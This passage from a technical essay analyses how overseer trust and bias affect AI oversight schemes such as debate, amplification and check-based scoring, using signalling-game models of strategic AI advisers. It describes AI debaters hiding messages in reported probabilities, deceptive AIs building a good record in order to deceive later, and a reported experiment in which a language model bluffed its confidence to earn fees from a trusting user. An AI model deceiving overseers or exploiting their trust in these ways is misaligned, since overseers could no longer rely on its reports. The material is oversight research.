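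Human answers vary, so Alice reports a probability for each step, for example 3/4 that a rater would call the study flawed. If Bob disputes the figure, raters answer the question many times, and Alice wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 3/4. The judge then accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does, and a false claim with probability at most 2/5, whatever Alice does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority widens the gap. The number of human answers needed grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task, where K is a number such that, for any other oracle 𝒪′,

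|P(M outputs 1 with 𝒪) − P(M outputs 1 with 𝒪′)| < K × (the largest difference between 𝒪 and 𝒪′ on any question).

In this model, the correct answer is defined as the one M would give if the human answered every question. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same work, describes the aim as giving the AIs the incentives that unlimited human judgement would give them. If the human's answers are skewed, the debaters learn to predict those answers, and the theorem still holds, so the debate efficiently produces the skewed result.

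K limits how much a biased overseer can skew the result. If a prior shifts the probability of every human answer by s, the probability of the final output moves by less than K × s. M by definition gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, so the right answer keeps its majority as long as K × s is below 1/6. The overseer can therefore be off by 16 percentage points on every question if K = 1, but by only 0.16 percentage points if K = 100.

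The size of K depends on how the instructions combine the answers. K is about 1 if they report one judgement picked at random, and about 100 if they require all 100 judgements to be favourable. In the second case, if each judgement is favourable 99.9% of the time, all 100 are favourable 90% of the time. A distrustful overseer who lowers each judgement's chance of being favourable by one percentage point cuts that 90% to 33%.

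Asking more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. Taken literally, the protocol with K = 1 calls for about 20 million answers to the disputed question. That many answers would give a very precise estimate of the share of raters who say "flawed", but if raters are too trusting, that share is wrong however precisely it is measured.

The skew considered so far is the same whichever debater it benefits, but an honesty prior is usually about a particular speaker. The oracle in the theorem receives only the question, which is why both debaters can predict its answer. Raters who know that Alice made the disputed report, and who distrust her, may answer differently than they would if given only the question. With K = 1, her report has to be within 1/600 of their share, so distrust that moves the raters by one percentage point makes her lose disputes over accurate reports. If the raters instead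 tend to confirm any number she gives, Bob can't win a dispute over a false one. The 3/5 and 2/5 then no longer hold. Asking raters the question without telling them who said what would restore the theorem's condition, provided they can answer it without relying on a debater's word.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how to handle an oracle that answers some questions wrongly. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces debate with protocols for a single AI, because two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, may not be available. This does not solve the oracle problem, since the new protocols also rely on a human oracle. Zhang and colleagues point out that such analyses treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct.

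### Probabilities in place of answers

In the 2023 protocol, Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps a human could check, and that argument may be impossibly long. Splitting a claim into ever smaller subclaims avoids this, but it allows what researchers call an obfuscated argument. For example, suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but no one can find its factors. Alice says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims each range contains none. Bob knows one of these claims is false but can't tell which.

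In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond by letting Bob, the estimator, be uncertain. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. She earns a reward if his probabilities are inconsistent in the direction she named. In the last round, his probability is compared with a human answer.

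The guarantee depends on a stability number ρ. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most e, the combined answer must be wrong with probability at most ρe. For instance, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4. In the corrected version of July 2026, which repairs an error in how an earlier draft defined stability, an honest Alice with a stable argument of d levels earns on average at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Bob can hold any Alice to at most

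(the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small amount that he can reduce with more computing.

Stability gives some protection against a prior that only a few judges have. If one judge in 200 would get the final questions wrong, each answer to them is wrong with probability 0.5%. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the top answer is then wrong with probability at most 0.5% × 4³ = 32%, even if the errors all occur together. But if every judge has the same wrong prior, every answer decided by that prior is wrong, and the limit exceeds 100%.

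Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has worked, but a small bias towards her would also spoil this test. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/256, or about 0.004. If the last-round judge's bias moves the answer one percentage point in whichever direction she named, her payoff rises by 0.01, and an Alice who is always wrong would pass. The protocol as they define it avoids this because the human sees only the disputed evidence. In their looser advice for experiments, the judge decides directly whether Bob's estimate is right, so an experimenter would have to hide whose estimate it is.

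### A verdict that rests on one step

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They measure this as debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits from the question and the transcript that the judge needs to decide correctly. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most log₂ s + 3 bits. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, she needs at least log₂ n bits. They also show that debates can decide essentially everything in PSPACE with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n, which they put at around 20 for a question a million bits long.

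Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit, and Bob names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, which takes log₂ s bits for a circuit of s gates, and then three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. Almost all the bits she reads serve to identify the gate, and her verdict depends only on whether that gate's value follows from its inputs.

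Checking only one step is an advantage if the judge's mistakes are occasional slips. If she slips once in a thousand steps, she would make about a thousand mistakes in checking a million steps, but by checking one step she gets only one debate in a thousand wrong. It is a disadvantage if her mistakes come from trusting Alice, because Alice can put a false step wherever the judge is likely to believe her. The judge also has only one observation to weigh against her prior, and a single check that is right 80% of the time can overrule only priors between 0.2 and 0.8.

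A judge's belief about a debater's honesty doesn't matter when the judge only has to check a logic gate. If both inputs to an AND gate are 1 and Alice gave its value as 0, the judge can tell she is wrong without considering whether she is honest. The theorem assumes that the judge never gets such a step wrong, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how questions about human values would change the count.

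### Correct verdicts that carry other messages

Even with a perfect judge, the winning arguments may convey more than is needed to establish the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater in the 2023 protocol who wants to pass on a hidden fact. In the paper's example, the debater proves that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that points to neglected maintenance as the cause.

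In the formal analysis, Alice raises or lowers each reported probability by a small amount Δ, depending on the hidden fact. Holland and colleagues prove that if Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is about 150K, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what it should be. The information she passes on grows with Δ² times the number of steps. With K = 1, this bound limits each shift to about 0.04 percentage points, so she would need several million steps to reveal much about the hidden fact.

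They also propose fixing this by letting Bob challenge the average error over a run of W reports. This exposes any steady tilt of at least 1/(d√W), so 256 reports are enough to expose the largest tilt that would otherwise go unnoticed. An untilted Alice with a true claim still wins at least 3/5 of the time, but a tilted one wins at most 1/150 of the time.

The formal guarantees all use the human oracle as the standard of accuracy, so they don't address a biased overseer. The proposed remedy would enforce the overseer's bias. If raters are consistently too trusting, a debater who reports unbiased probabilities drifts away from their judgments in one direction, and Bob can have that debater disqualified.

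### Letting the critic overwrite some answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a guarantee that holds even when some human answers are wrong. He separates two assumptions behind the theorems: that the human would reach a safe answer if she could work through the whole task, and that debate reaches the same answer with less effort. A systematic bias breaks the first assumption, however well the debate works.

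He therefore replaces the error-free human with one who is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, in unknown places. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her, under an additional rule:

1. Bob chooses a classifier, which marks some questions as rejected.
2. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of questions, measured on some agreed distribution μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the human, Bob may replace her answer with any answer he likes.

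If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every such replacement. If the human's mistakes fit within ε, Bob can correct them all, so a false claim can't win by relying on them.

A list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggests taking a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a question, and resetting him to the snapshot each time keeps his answers consistent. The organisers sample questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff has to have thought about the whole debate in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

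In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since many of the questions put to the human have no known answers to check hers against. Irving replied that in some cases a larger team of experts with more time can give more accurate answers, which gives some idea of ε if μ is known. Otherwise, one could raise ε until the AIs stop making progress on the task and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing". It sets ε by whether the AIs make progress, so it doesn't measure how often the human is wrong.

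Wei Dai's other objection is that some true claims could no longer win. Suppose the question is whether a particular program ever stops running, and the human is an oracle who knows the answer for every program. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can reject them all. Unless Alice can prove the answer without the oracle, she loses even when she is right. Irving's reply deals only with setting ε and doesn't answer this objection.

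### Whether errors caused by trust fit within ε

Whether the guarantees hold depends on μ, the distribution of questions. Irving warns that the questions trained debaters end up putting to the judge may be very different from the ones people normally face. The human may be right about nearly all ordinary questions but wrong about most of the strange ones that a debate produces.

An honesty prior is likely to concentrate the overseer's errors, because it gives many of them the same cause, and a debater can look for the questions where that cause operates. In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit an image showed by revealing six pixels to a neural network that acted as judge. When the pixels were random, the judge's mistakes were scattered fairly widely over the digits. When the debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%,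 but the lies that still succeeded were concentrated on eights and nines. The experiment shows that debate can make errors rarer while concentrating them where the judge is weak. It doesn't show how far debaters could steer a person, because the researchers attributed the concentration to a rule of the game that favoured those digits.

Suppose the engineer has only the AI's word to rely on for 2% of ordinary questions, and a dishonest Alice can raise this share to 30% for the questions that end a debate. The engineer trusts Alice and gets all of these wrong. Let ε be 5%.

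If μ is the distribution of ordinary questions, the errors fit within ε, so Bob can overwrite all of them and have 3% left over. Because questions that end debates are rare in ordinary life, he may be able to use that 3% to reject most of the ones an honest Alice needs, which is Wei Dai's objection again. If μ is the distribution of questions that end debates, 30% of the answers are wrong and Bob can overwrite only 5%, so Alice can win with a false claim.

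Testing may not reveal this. If one AI in ten is dishonest, the engineer's average error rate across all AIs is about 3%, which looks safe. But that average combines no errors from trusting honest AIs with errors on 30% of questions from trusting dishonest ones. An ε measured on honest AIs therefore can't be used to estimate the error rate with a dishonest one. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, made the related point that tiredness may cause mostly random errors, while manipulation causes errors in a chosen direction.

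But the shared cause also helps Bob. Irving notes that a Bob with limited computing power can only reject sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. Unlike scattered errors, errors caused by trust can be described with one short rule: "reject any question that the engineer can answer only by believing Alice." If the protocol enforced that rule directly, by not counting such answers, it wouldn't need an estimate of ε.

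### Errors in an amplification tree

In amplification, the overseer combines answers at every node of a tree of subquestions, so her bias can affect the result at each node. Suppose the AI tells the engineer that a function locks the ledger before writing to it, when it doesn't. She believes the reply and concludes that the ledger module is safe. One level up, where the false reply is no longer visible, that conclusion is one of several replies that all look fine, so she concludes that the program is correct. If the AI then trains on her conclusion, it may give the same wrong answer next time without being asked any subquestions.

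How quickly errors grow depends on how the overseer combines the answers. If she needs 50 sub-answers to all be right, and each one she accepts has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, all 50 will be right about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If she instead takes the majority of five independent replies, each wrong 10% of the time, the result is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Distrust has the opposite effect. Suppose all 50 sub-answers are true, but the engineer has a 2% chance of rejecting each one. She then approves a correct program only 36% of the time. If she rejects 10% of true sub-answers, she approves it 0.5% of the time, and the method is useless for any claim that depends on many parts. An overseer who considers herself only slightly sceptical of each sub-answer may be rejecting nearly every such claim.

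An obvious remedy is to ask each subquestion five times and take the majority. Whether it works depends on where the 2% comes from.

| Cause of the 2% error | All 50 right, asking once | All 50 right, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| A new slip each time | 36% | 99.6% |
| The same misjudgement whenever that question comes up | 36% | 36% |
| One belief about the AI that decides all 50 answers | 98% | 98% |

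Repetition removes slips but not the other two kinds of error, because the engineer brings the same belief to every copy of the question. The last row has a high success rate because the errors all occur in the same 2% of cases, but in those cases every sub-answer is unreliable and they all agree. As Irving concluded about systematic errors, the procedure has to ask different questions, ones the human doesn't get wrong. For the ledger, the engineer could ask for the line that takes the lock and read it, instead of asking again whether the function is safe.

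Splitting up the work can also create errors. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Counting only passed checks

In Zhang and colleagues' scoring rule, a score starts at 1, each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, and one failure sets it to zero and ends the review. The rule's guarantee allows for human error. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q, so its expected score never rises above 1, and the chance that its score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This holds for any strategy the AI uses, even if the AI adapts to every question and the reviewer stops whenever she likes.

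The overseer can still follow her suspicions. The AI's explanations don't add to the score, but they can guide her next question. To keep the guarantee, she mixes her own questions with random checks from a list fixed in advance. If only half the checks are random and we assume the others catch nothing, the organiser of the conference schedule needs 119 passes instead of 59.

The score is not the probability that the claim is true. Two passes of the 80/20 check let through 4% of false claims and 64% of true ones. If nine in ten claims from such AIs are true, fewer than 1% of the accepted claims are false, but if only one in ten is true, 36% of the accepted claims are false. The rule keeps the honesty prior out of the verdict, but anyone deciding how much to rely on an accepted claim still needs that prior.

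The prior can also affect how carefully the reviewer does the checks. The guarantee needs a lower limit c on the probability that she does a check properly, and that limit must hold after every possible conversation, including a long and friendly one. With c = 0.9, the engineer needs three passes of the 80/20 check, and a false claim gets through at most 2% of the time. If she comes to trust the AI and does only half the checks properly, a false claim can get through 0.6³ = 22% of the time, even though her score still meets the 5% limit. Distrust also does harm, because an organiser who wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks will approve a perfect schedule only 30% of the time over 59 checks.

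In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a language model acting as the reviewer rejected most of the wrong answers that another model had been instructed to defend. The simulations involved no people, so they can't be used to estimate c for a human. When a program can do the check, as a proof assistant does for a mathematical proof, the overseer's trust can't make the check less careful. She still has to make sure that the formal statement the program checked means the same as the claim she was asked to judge.

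## Allowing for an AI that adapts its claims to the overseer's trust

The calculations so far treated the AI's claims as fixed. An AI that wants a particular verdict will choose its claims based on how the overseer is likely to interpret them, and an overseer who knows this will interpret them differently. Economists model this problem as a signalling game. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and may be one of several types, such as honest or strategic. It sends a message, and the receiver acts on it. In an equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is separating if the types send different messages, so the receiver can tell them apart, and pooling if they send the same one.

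### The approval game

Suppose half of all programs are safe, and an AI adviser knows which ones. An honest adviser reports the truth, while a strategic adviser wants every program approved and always says "safe". The engineer approves a program only if she is at least 80% confident that it is safe, which is the right rule if approving an unsafe program is four times as bad as rejecting a safe one.

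Let h be the probability that the adviser is honest. Both types call the safe half of programs "safe", but only strategic advisers say it of the unsafe half. So

probability of safe after "safe" = ½ / [½ + ½(1 − h)] = 1/(2 − h).

This reaches 0.8 when h is 0.75. Above that value she approves every program the adviser calls safe, so a strategic adviser has no better option than to keep calling programs safe. Below it she approves nothing. Approving only some of the programs called safe wouldn't help, because a strategic adviser would still call every unsafe program safe. She can fully believe a report of "unsafe" at any level of trust, since only an honest adviser makes one.

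Suppose the engineer has the wrong prior. If she believes h is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, she is 91% sure after each "safe" report and approves the program, but only two thirds of the programs she approves are safe. If she believes h is 0.6 when it is really 0.9, she is only 71% sure and rejects every program reported "safe", although 91% of them are safe.

We can compare the two mistakes by counting a rejected safe program as one unit of harm and an approved unsafe one as four. Over 100 programs, the trusting engineer approves 25 unsafe ones, causing 100 units of harm, but would have caused 50 by rejecting everything. The distrustful engineer causes 50 units, but would have caused 20 by believing the adviser.

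A check narrows the difference between the two engineers. With the earlier 80/20 check, a clean result justifies approval at any h, and a flaw justifies rejection unless h is above about 0.94. Both engineers would then follow the check, and even if h is actually 0.5, 89% of the programs they approved would be safe.

### Messages that cost nothing

In the approval game, the engineer doesn't know what the adviser wants, whereas the receiver in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) knows the sender's motives. The sender's messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify them.

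For example, suppose the engineer has to set a spending limit for the payment program, somewhere from 0 to 100. The AI knows the right limit, x, but would like her to set x + 5. If she believed its reports, it would add 5 to each. If she subtracted 5, it would add 10, and so on without end. Sobel and Crawford proved that in equilibrium the AI in effect reports only which of several intervals x lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, later corrected part of the proof and confirmed the theorem.)

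If all values of x are equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the error, each interval is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 5, the AI can distinguish at most three intervals in its reports: 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. When x is 13, the best limit for the AI is about 18, which is equally far from 7 and 30, the limits that the two neighbouring reports produce. If the bias is 25 or more, the AI can't convey any information about x.

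A known bias therefore leaves the engineer with less precise information, but doesn't deceive her on average. When she hears "top interval", she sets the limit at 73, which is too high about as often as it is too low. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) even found, in *Bayesian Bullshit*, that a receiver is sometimes better off not knowing whether the sender is informed.

### Credulous listeners and inflated claims

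The result changes if some engineers believe whatever the AI reports. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, assume that a share α of listeners are credulous and the rest are sceptical, and that x has no upper limit. Suppose the AI wants the average limit across all engineers to be x + b, and adds an amount c to each report. The credulous set x + c. The sceptics know the AI's strategy, subtract c and set x. The AI gets the average it wants when

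α(x + c) + (1 − α)x = x + b, which gives c = b/α.

With b = 5 and half the engineers credulous, the AI adds 10 to every report. The sceptics recover x exactly, which is impossible in Sobel and Crawford's model. The AI doesn't add more because the credulous engineers would overshoot the limit it wants.

The sceptics need to know both b and the AI's own estimate of α. Kartik and colleagues note that the sender only has to believe, perhaps wrongly, that a listener might be credulous. If the AI thinks a quarter of engineers are credulous, it adds 20, and a sceptic who subtracts 10 still ends up 10 too high.

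Decoding also fails near the top of a limited scale. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) analyses this for a scale such as 0 to 100. The AI can't report more than 100, so above some cutoff its reports are all at or near the maximum, and a sceptic can't tell the cases apart. The paper's formulas give the following figures for a bias of 5.

| Share of engineers who are credulous | Amount added to each report | Highest value the reports reveal exactly |
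|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 95 |
| 50% | 10 | 88 |
| 30% | 17 | 82 |
| None | no fixed amount | none, only three intervals |

Teaching people to be sceptical can therefore backfire. When the credulous share falls from 50% to 30%, the remaining credulous people are misled by 17 instead of 10, and the sceptics can decode a smaller part of the range. Ottaviani and Squintani suggest reducing the sender's bias instead. They also find that a listener who is certain to be credulous does better than one who is certain to be strategic. In this example, the credulous engineer is typically off by 5 and the strategic one by about 13.

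That comparison depends on the AI aiming only slightly higher than the engineer does. The strategic adviser in the approval game seeks approval however bad the program is, so it has no reason to avoid overshooting, and the engineer's credulity offers no protection. Decoding also fails for its report of "safe", because that is the highest report available.

Penalties for lying have a similar effect to credulous listeners. In Kartik (2008), *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the sender faces a penalty that rises with the size of the lie, for instance because an auditor may catch it. Reports get closer to the truth as the penalty rises, but if the scale is limited, some high values always get the same report. Kartik also explains that a sender would exaggerate even when nobody is fooled, because a listener who expects exaggeration marks down a truthful report. If the engineer is used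 to subtracting 10, an honest AI that reports 70 gets a limit of 60.

### Building credibility in order to spend it

An overseer who works with the same AI for months will judge it by its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy gains by giving accurate information for a while, and then uses the resulting trust to deceive when doing so is worthwhile.

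How much a good record should raise the engineer's trust depends on how a dishonest AI would have behaved. Suppose she starts with 60% trust and the AI then answers three questions correctly, as she later confirms. If she thinks a dishonest AI would have lied on each question half the time, the record is eight times as probable from an honest AI, and her trust rises to 92%. But if a dishonest AI would in fact have told the truth on all three in order to be trusted later, the record is no evidence of honesty and her trust should stay at 60%. In the approval game, she would approve the next "safe" program at 92% trust but reject it at 60%. Her prior is the same in both cases, so the mistake comes from her assumption about how a dishonest AI behaves.

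Even so, the early answers were true, and she could use them. An engineer who ignored the AI from the start would not have had them.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, by Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), applies these ideas to AI oracles, which can affect the world only by sending messages. It proposes training two chess advisers that are far stronger than the player they advise, one to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind of adviser, but not which kind they have. The paper reports no experiments, but two of its small examples show when a record can reveal an adviser's type.

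In the first, a player opens two doors out of many. One hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. Before each choice, an oracle that knows what is behind every door recommends one. A friendly oracle recommends the door with the great prize first. A hostile oracle won't do the same, because it would have to give the player the great prize for a chance to deny them the small one. In this separating equilibrium, the first recommendation reveals whether the oracle is friendly, so a player who finds the great prize can safely follow the second recommendation.

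The second example adds a trap behind one door. The trap goes off only if the player opens that door second, and it does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle will now give away the great prize so that the player trusts it about the second door. A friendly oracle can't prove its loyalty in the first round, because a hostile one would do the same. For an overseer, good behaviour is evidence of honesty when a dishonest AI would lose more by faking it than it could later gain from being trusted. A good record on minor tasks is therefore weak evidence of honesty on a task where a single deception would gain a dishonest AI more than it gave up on all of them.

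Miller and colleagues also point out that it can be right to follow an oracle that is probably hostile. If one of N doors hides a prize and the player has no other information, following the oracle improves the player's chance of winning whenever the probability that it is friendly exceeds 1/N. With 100 doors, 2% trust is enough. The approval game requires 75% trust because the engineer can safely reject the program instead.

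### What suspicion does to an honest adviser

An honest AI may also adapt to the overseer's beliefs. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) considers an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants. The decision maker suspects the adviser may be biased towards one decision. The adviser then has a reason to lie, because recommending that decision, even when it is right, makes the adviser look biased. In the repeated version of the game, wanting good advice to be followed later is enough to make the adviser care about looking biased.

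Suppose the engineer in the approval game starts out 80% sure that the AI is honest and doesn't find out whether each program was really safe. Strategic advisers always say "safe" and honest ones say it half the time, so if the AI calls the first program safe, her trust falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 67%. That is below the 75% she requires, so she will reject the second program if the AI calls it safe too. If the AI calls the first program unsafe, she concludes that it is honest and will believe it about the second. An honest AI that cares much more about the second program therefore has a reason to call the first one unsafe when it isn't.

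If the engineer realizes this, "unsafe" is no longer good evidence either. Morris shows that when an adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information, even though it wants the same outcome as the person it advises. Finding out the truth afterwards would help the engineer here. Both types of AI call safe programs "safe", so when the honest AI does so and she later confirms it, her trust stays at 80%.

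Suspicion can also push advice in the other direction. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) describes circumstances in which unbiased experts take the suspect position to protect their reputations. So even if an overseer knows that an honest AI is reacting to her suspicion, she can't tell which way to correct its advice without knowing the details.

Miller and colleagues expect a similar problem in chess. The best move may look strange to a human player, so a friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can recognise as good. The oracle's greater skill helps less when the player doubts the oracle more.

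### Disagreement that more messages cannot settle

*Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) shows that whether a long conversation reveals the truth can depend on what the engineer believed at first, even if the engineer reasons perfectly and hears an unlimited number of messages. In the paper's model, the sender receives a stream of clues about a yes-or-no question, each correct 75% of the time, and sends a message after each one. A good sender passes the clues on faithfully, so if the program is safe, 75% of the messages are "safe".

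A single-minded sender, who always wants approval, can produce the same pattern by saying "safe" at random 75% of the time, which Cheng and Hsiaw call mimicking. A listener who hears "safe" 75% of the time learns only that this isn't a good sender describing an unsafe program. She therefore learns no more from unlimited messages than from a single "safe" in the approval game. If she started with even odds that the program was safe, her confidence that it is safe rises to 1/(2 − h) in both cases.

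A malevolent sender, who wants the listener to be wrong, can reverse every clue, which Cheng and Hsiaw call mirroring. If 75% of the messages are "safe", then either the program is safe and the sender is good, or the program is unsafe and the sender is malevolent. An engineer who began with even odds on the program ends up believing it is safe with probability h, her initial trust in the sender. If one engineer trusts the sender at 90% and another at 10%, the same messages leave the first 90% confident that the program is safe and the second 10% confident. Further messages don't change either view, even though both engineers reason correctly. The 2022 version of *Bayesian Doublespeak* adds that when the sender is likely enough to be bad, listeners can end up worse off than if they had ignored every message.

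Letting listeners learn the truth at a penalty doesn't stop either strategy. Suppose a listener loses 1 point for a wrong verdict of either kind and 0.1 points for checking. She will check only if her chance of being wrong is at least 10%, which in the mimicking case with even odds means h must be below about 0.89. The most trusting listeners don't check, so the sender can still mislead them and has no reason to become honest.

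Concern for reputation can work better, because some bad senders will report honestly if listeners eventually learn the truth and the sender cares what they then think of it. Others will care enough to avoid deceiving listeners but not enough to be honest, and in equilibrium their messages convey nothing. Cheng and Hsiaw also find that an organiser who doubts both the sender and the claim more than the listeners do may do best to allow only one message.

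### Several advisers

A second adviser helps if its honesty is independent of the first one's. In the approval game, an unsafe program then gets two "safe" reports only if both advisers are strategic, which happens with probability (1 − h)². The engineer's confidence after both say "safe" is 1/[1 + (1 − h)²], so she can approve once h reaches 0.5. If the advisers are copies of one model, they are probably either both honest or both strategic. In that case the second report adds nothing, and she still needs h to be at least 0.75.

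Debate tries to avoid this by giving the copies opposite aims, but that alone is not enough. Suppose neither debater can prove anything, each wants only to win, and the judge has no knowledge of her own to test their claims against. Whatever rule she uses to reach a verdict, the same speeches are available and the same combinations of them win whether the program is safe or unsafe. Under best play, Alice therefore has the same chance of winning in both cases, and the verdict gives no information about whether the program is safe. For the verdict to be informative, something must make false claims harder to defend than true ones.

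The clearest example is an AI that can prove what it says. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who can withhold facts but can prove whatever they do say. A sophisticated judge who knows what facts there could be and what the party wants can reach the right verdict with only one party, because she assumes the worst about anything it leaves out. For example, an AI that could show it had passed a test would do so, so she treats a missing result as a failure. An unsophisticated or poorly informed judge can't draw that conclusion. Adding competing parties doesn't generally solve this problem, but it does when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Every fact that hurts Alice then helps Bob, who will prove it, so the judge needs much less knowledge or sophistication.

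Many claims lie between proof and cheap talk because a sender can fake them but loses something by doing so. Vaccari (2023) studies such claims when two informed senders have opposed interests. In some equilibria, the judge always decides correctly, but only if she responds to an unexpected report by assuming that a sender has deliberately damaged its own case. These equilibria fail two standard tests of whether such beliefs are reasonable. Competition may also discourage experts from looking for evidence. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* studies experts who must invest in finding evidence and can then hide it. It finds that a decision maker may prefer one biased expert to several, even if the others are biased the opposite way.

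*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that when a decision has more than one dimension, two experts who both know the truth can reveal it completely through cheap talk, however biased they are. Suppose the engineer is setting a spending limit and a speed limit. Alice wants a higher spending limit than the engineer does, and Bob wants a higher speed limit. The engineer asks Alice only about speed and Bob only about spending, so neither has a reason to lie. In general, she asks each expert about the direction in which that expert's interests agree with hers. The method requires the two biases to point along different lines. If they are exact opposites, she can trust both experts only about the same thing.

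These results assume conditions that a debate between two copies of one model meets only in part.

| Condition | What depends on it | Debate between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed interests | Milgrom and Roberts' result for judges who know little | Met if each copy cares only about winning and they don't cooperate |
| Some party knows each relevant fact | Full disclosure | Met for facts the model knows, but the copies share the same gaps |
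| Parties can prove what they say | Full disclosure | Met for verified quotations, but not for claims about unquoted parts |
| Each adviser's honesty is independent | The value of two advisers agreeing | Not met |
| Biases lie along different lines | Battaglini's result | Not met, since one copy's win is the other's loss |

The engineer can therefore rely on the opposition between copies to bring out facts that the model knows and can quote. For everything else, she still has to weigh unverified statements by how much she trusts the speaker. Miller and colleagues also suggest letting a friendly and a hostile chess oracle debate in front of the player. This pair differs from two copies of one model because the friendly oracle's actual goal is for the player to choose well.

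### A language model in the strategic adviser's place

Whether real models behave like these senders has to be tested. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) presents a theory and an experiment on it. In the theory, an AI agent knows whether a task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user then either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports so as to earn fees. The user is unsure how honest or capable the agent is, and she has to delegate the task to see whether the agent succeeds.

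If every strategic agent bluffs and half of all tasks are easy, the odds that a high report comes from an easy task are 1 to 1 − h, the same as after "safe" in the approval game. The games differ in what happens after a failure. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user expected honest reports from them, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so they could bluff without penalty.

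Greater trust encourages bluffing. When the user thinks the agent is very likely to be honest, its reputation survives a failure, so a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task. When trust is lower, a failure can cost the agent its next fee. The agent then bluffs every time only if it values the present fee enough relative to the next one. Otherwise, it bluffs more often the more the user trusts it. An agent may also hide its ability by reporting low confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

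The researchers then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it its true chance of success on each task. They tested 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the present fee. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts it always would. It bluffed more when the user trusted it more, by about 15 percentage points over the full range of beliefs about its honesty. Nearly all of that increase disappeared once the researchers accounted for the model's estimate of how likely the user was to delegate. The model bluffed less than the theory predicts because it underestimated the user's trust, giving a 68% chance that she would accept a high report when she was certain to accept.

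In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its chance of being right. When asked directly, it reported 82% confidence on average and was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. When it reported 90% or more, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

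Arghal and colleagues calculate that, with the reporting they measured in the first experiment, a user who believes every report would lose 68% of what she could gain from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent reports could recover only 29% of that loss. The rest is unrecoverable because the reports no longer contain the information she needs, and this share rises from 59% when the user's trust is 10% to 95% when it is 90%. Suspicion does not always help either. When all agents are strategic and more than 73% of them are highly able, a user who believes every report does better than one who reasons carefully from wrong priors, because the careful user turns down too many agents that would have succeeded.

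The user in these experiments was a formula that applied Bayes' rule, and the model learned its incentives from a description of the game. The results show that a model will slant its reports to suit a trusting user when it is told of an incentive to do so. They don't show how people would respond to such reports, or how often a model would slant them without being told of the incentive.

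## Allowing for an AI that chooses which evidence to show

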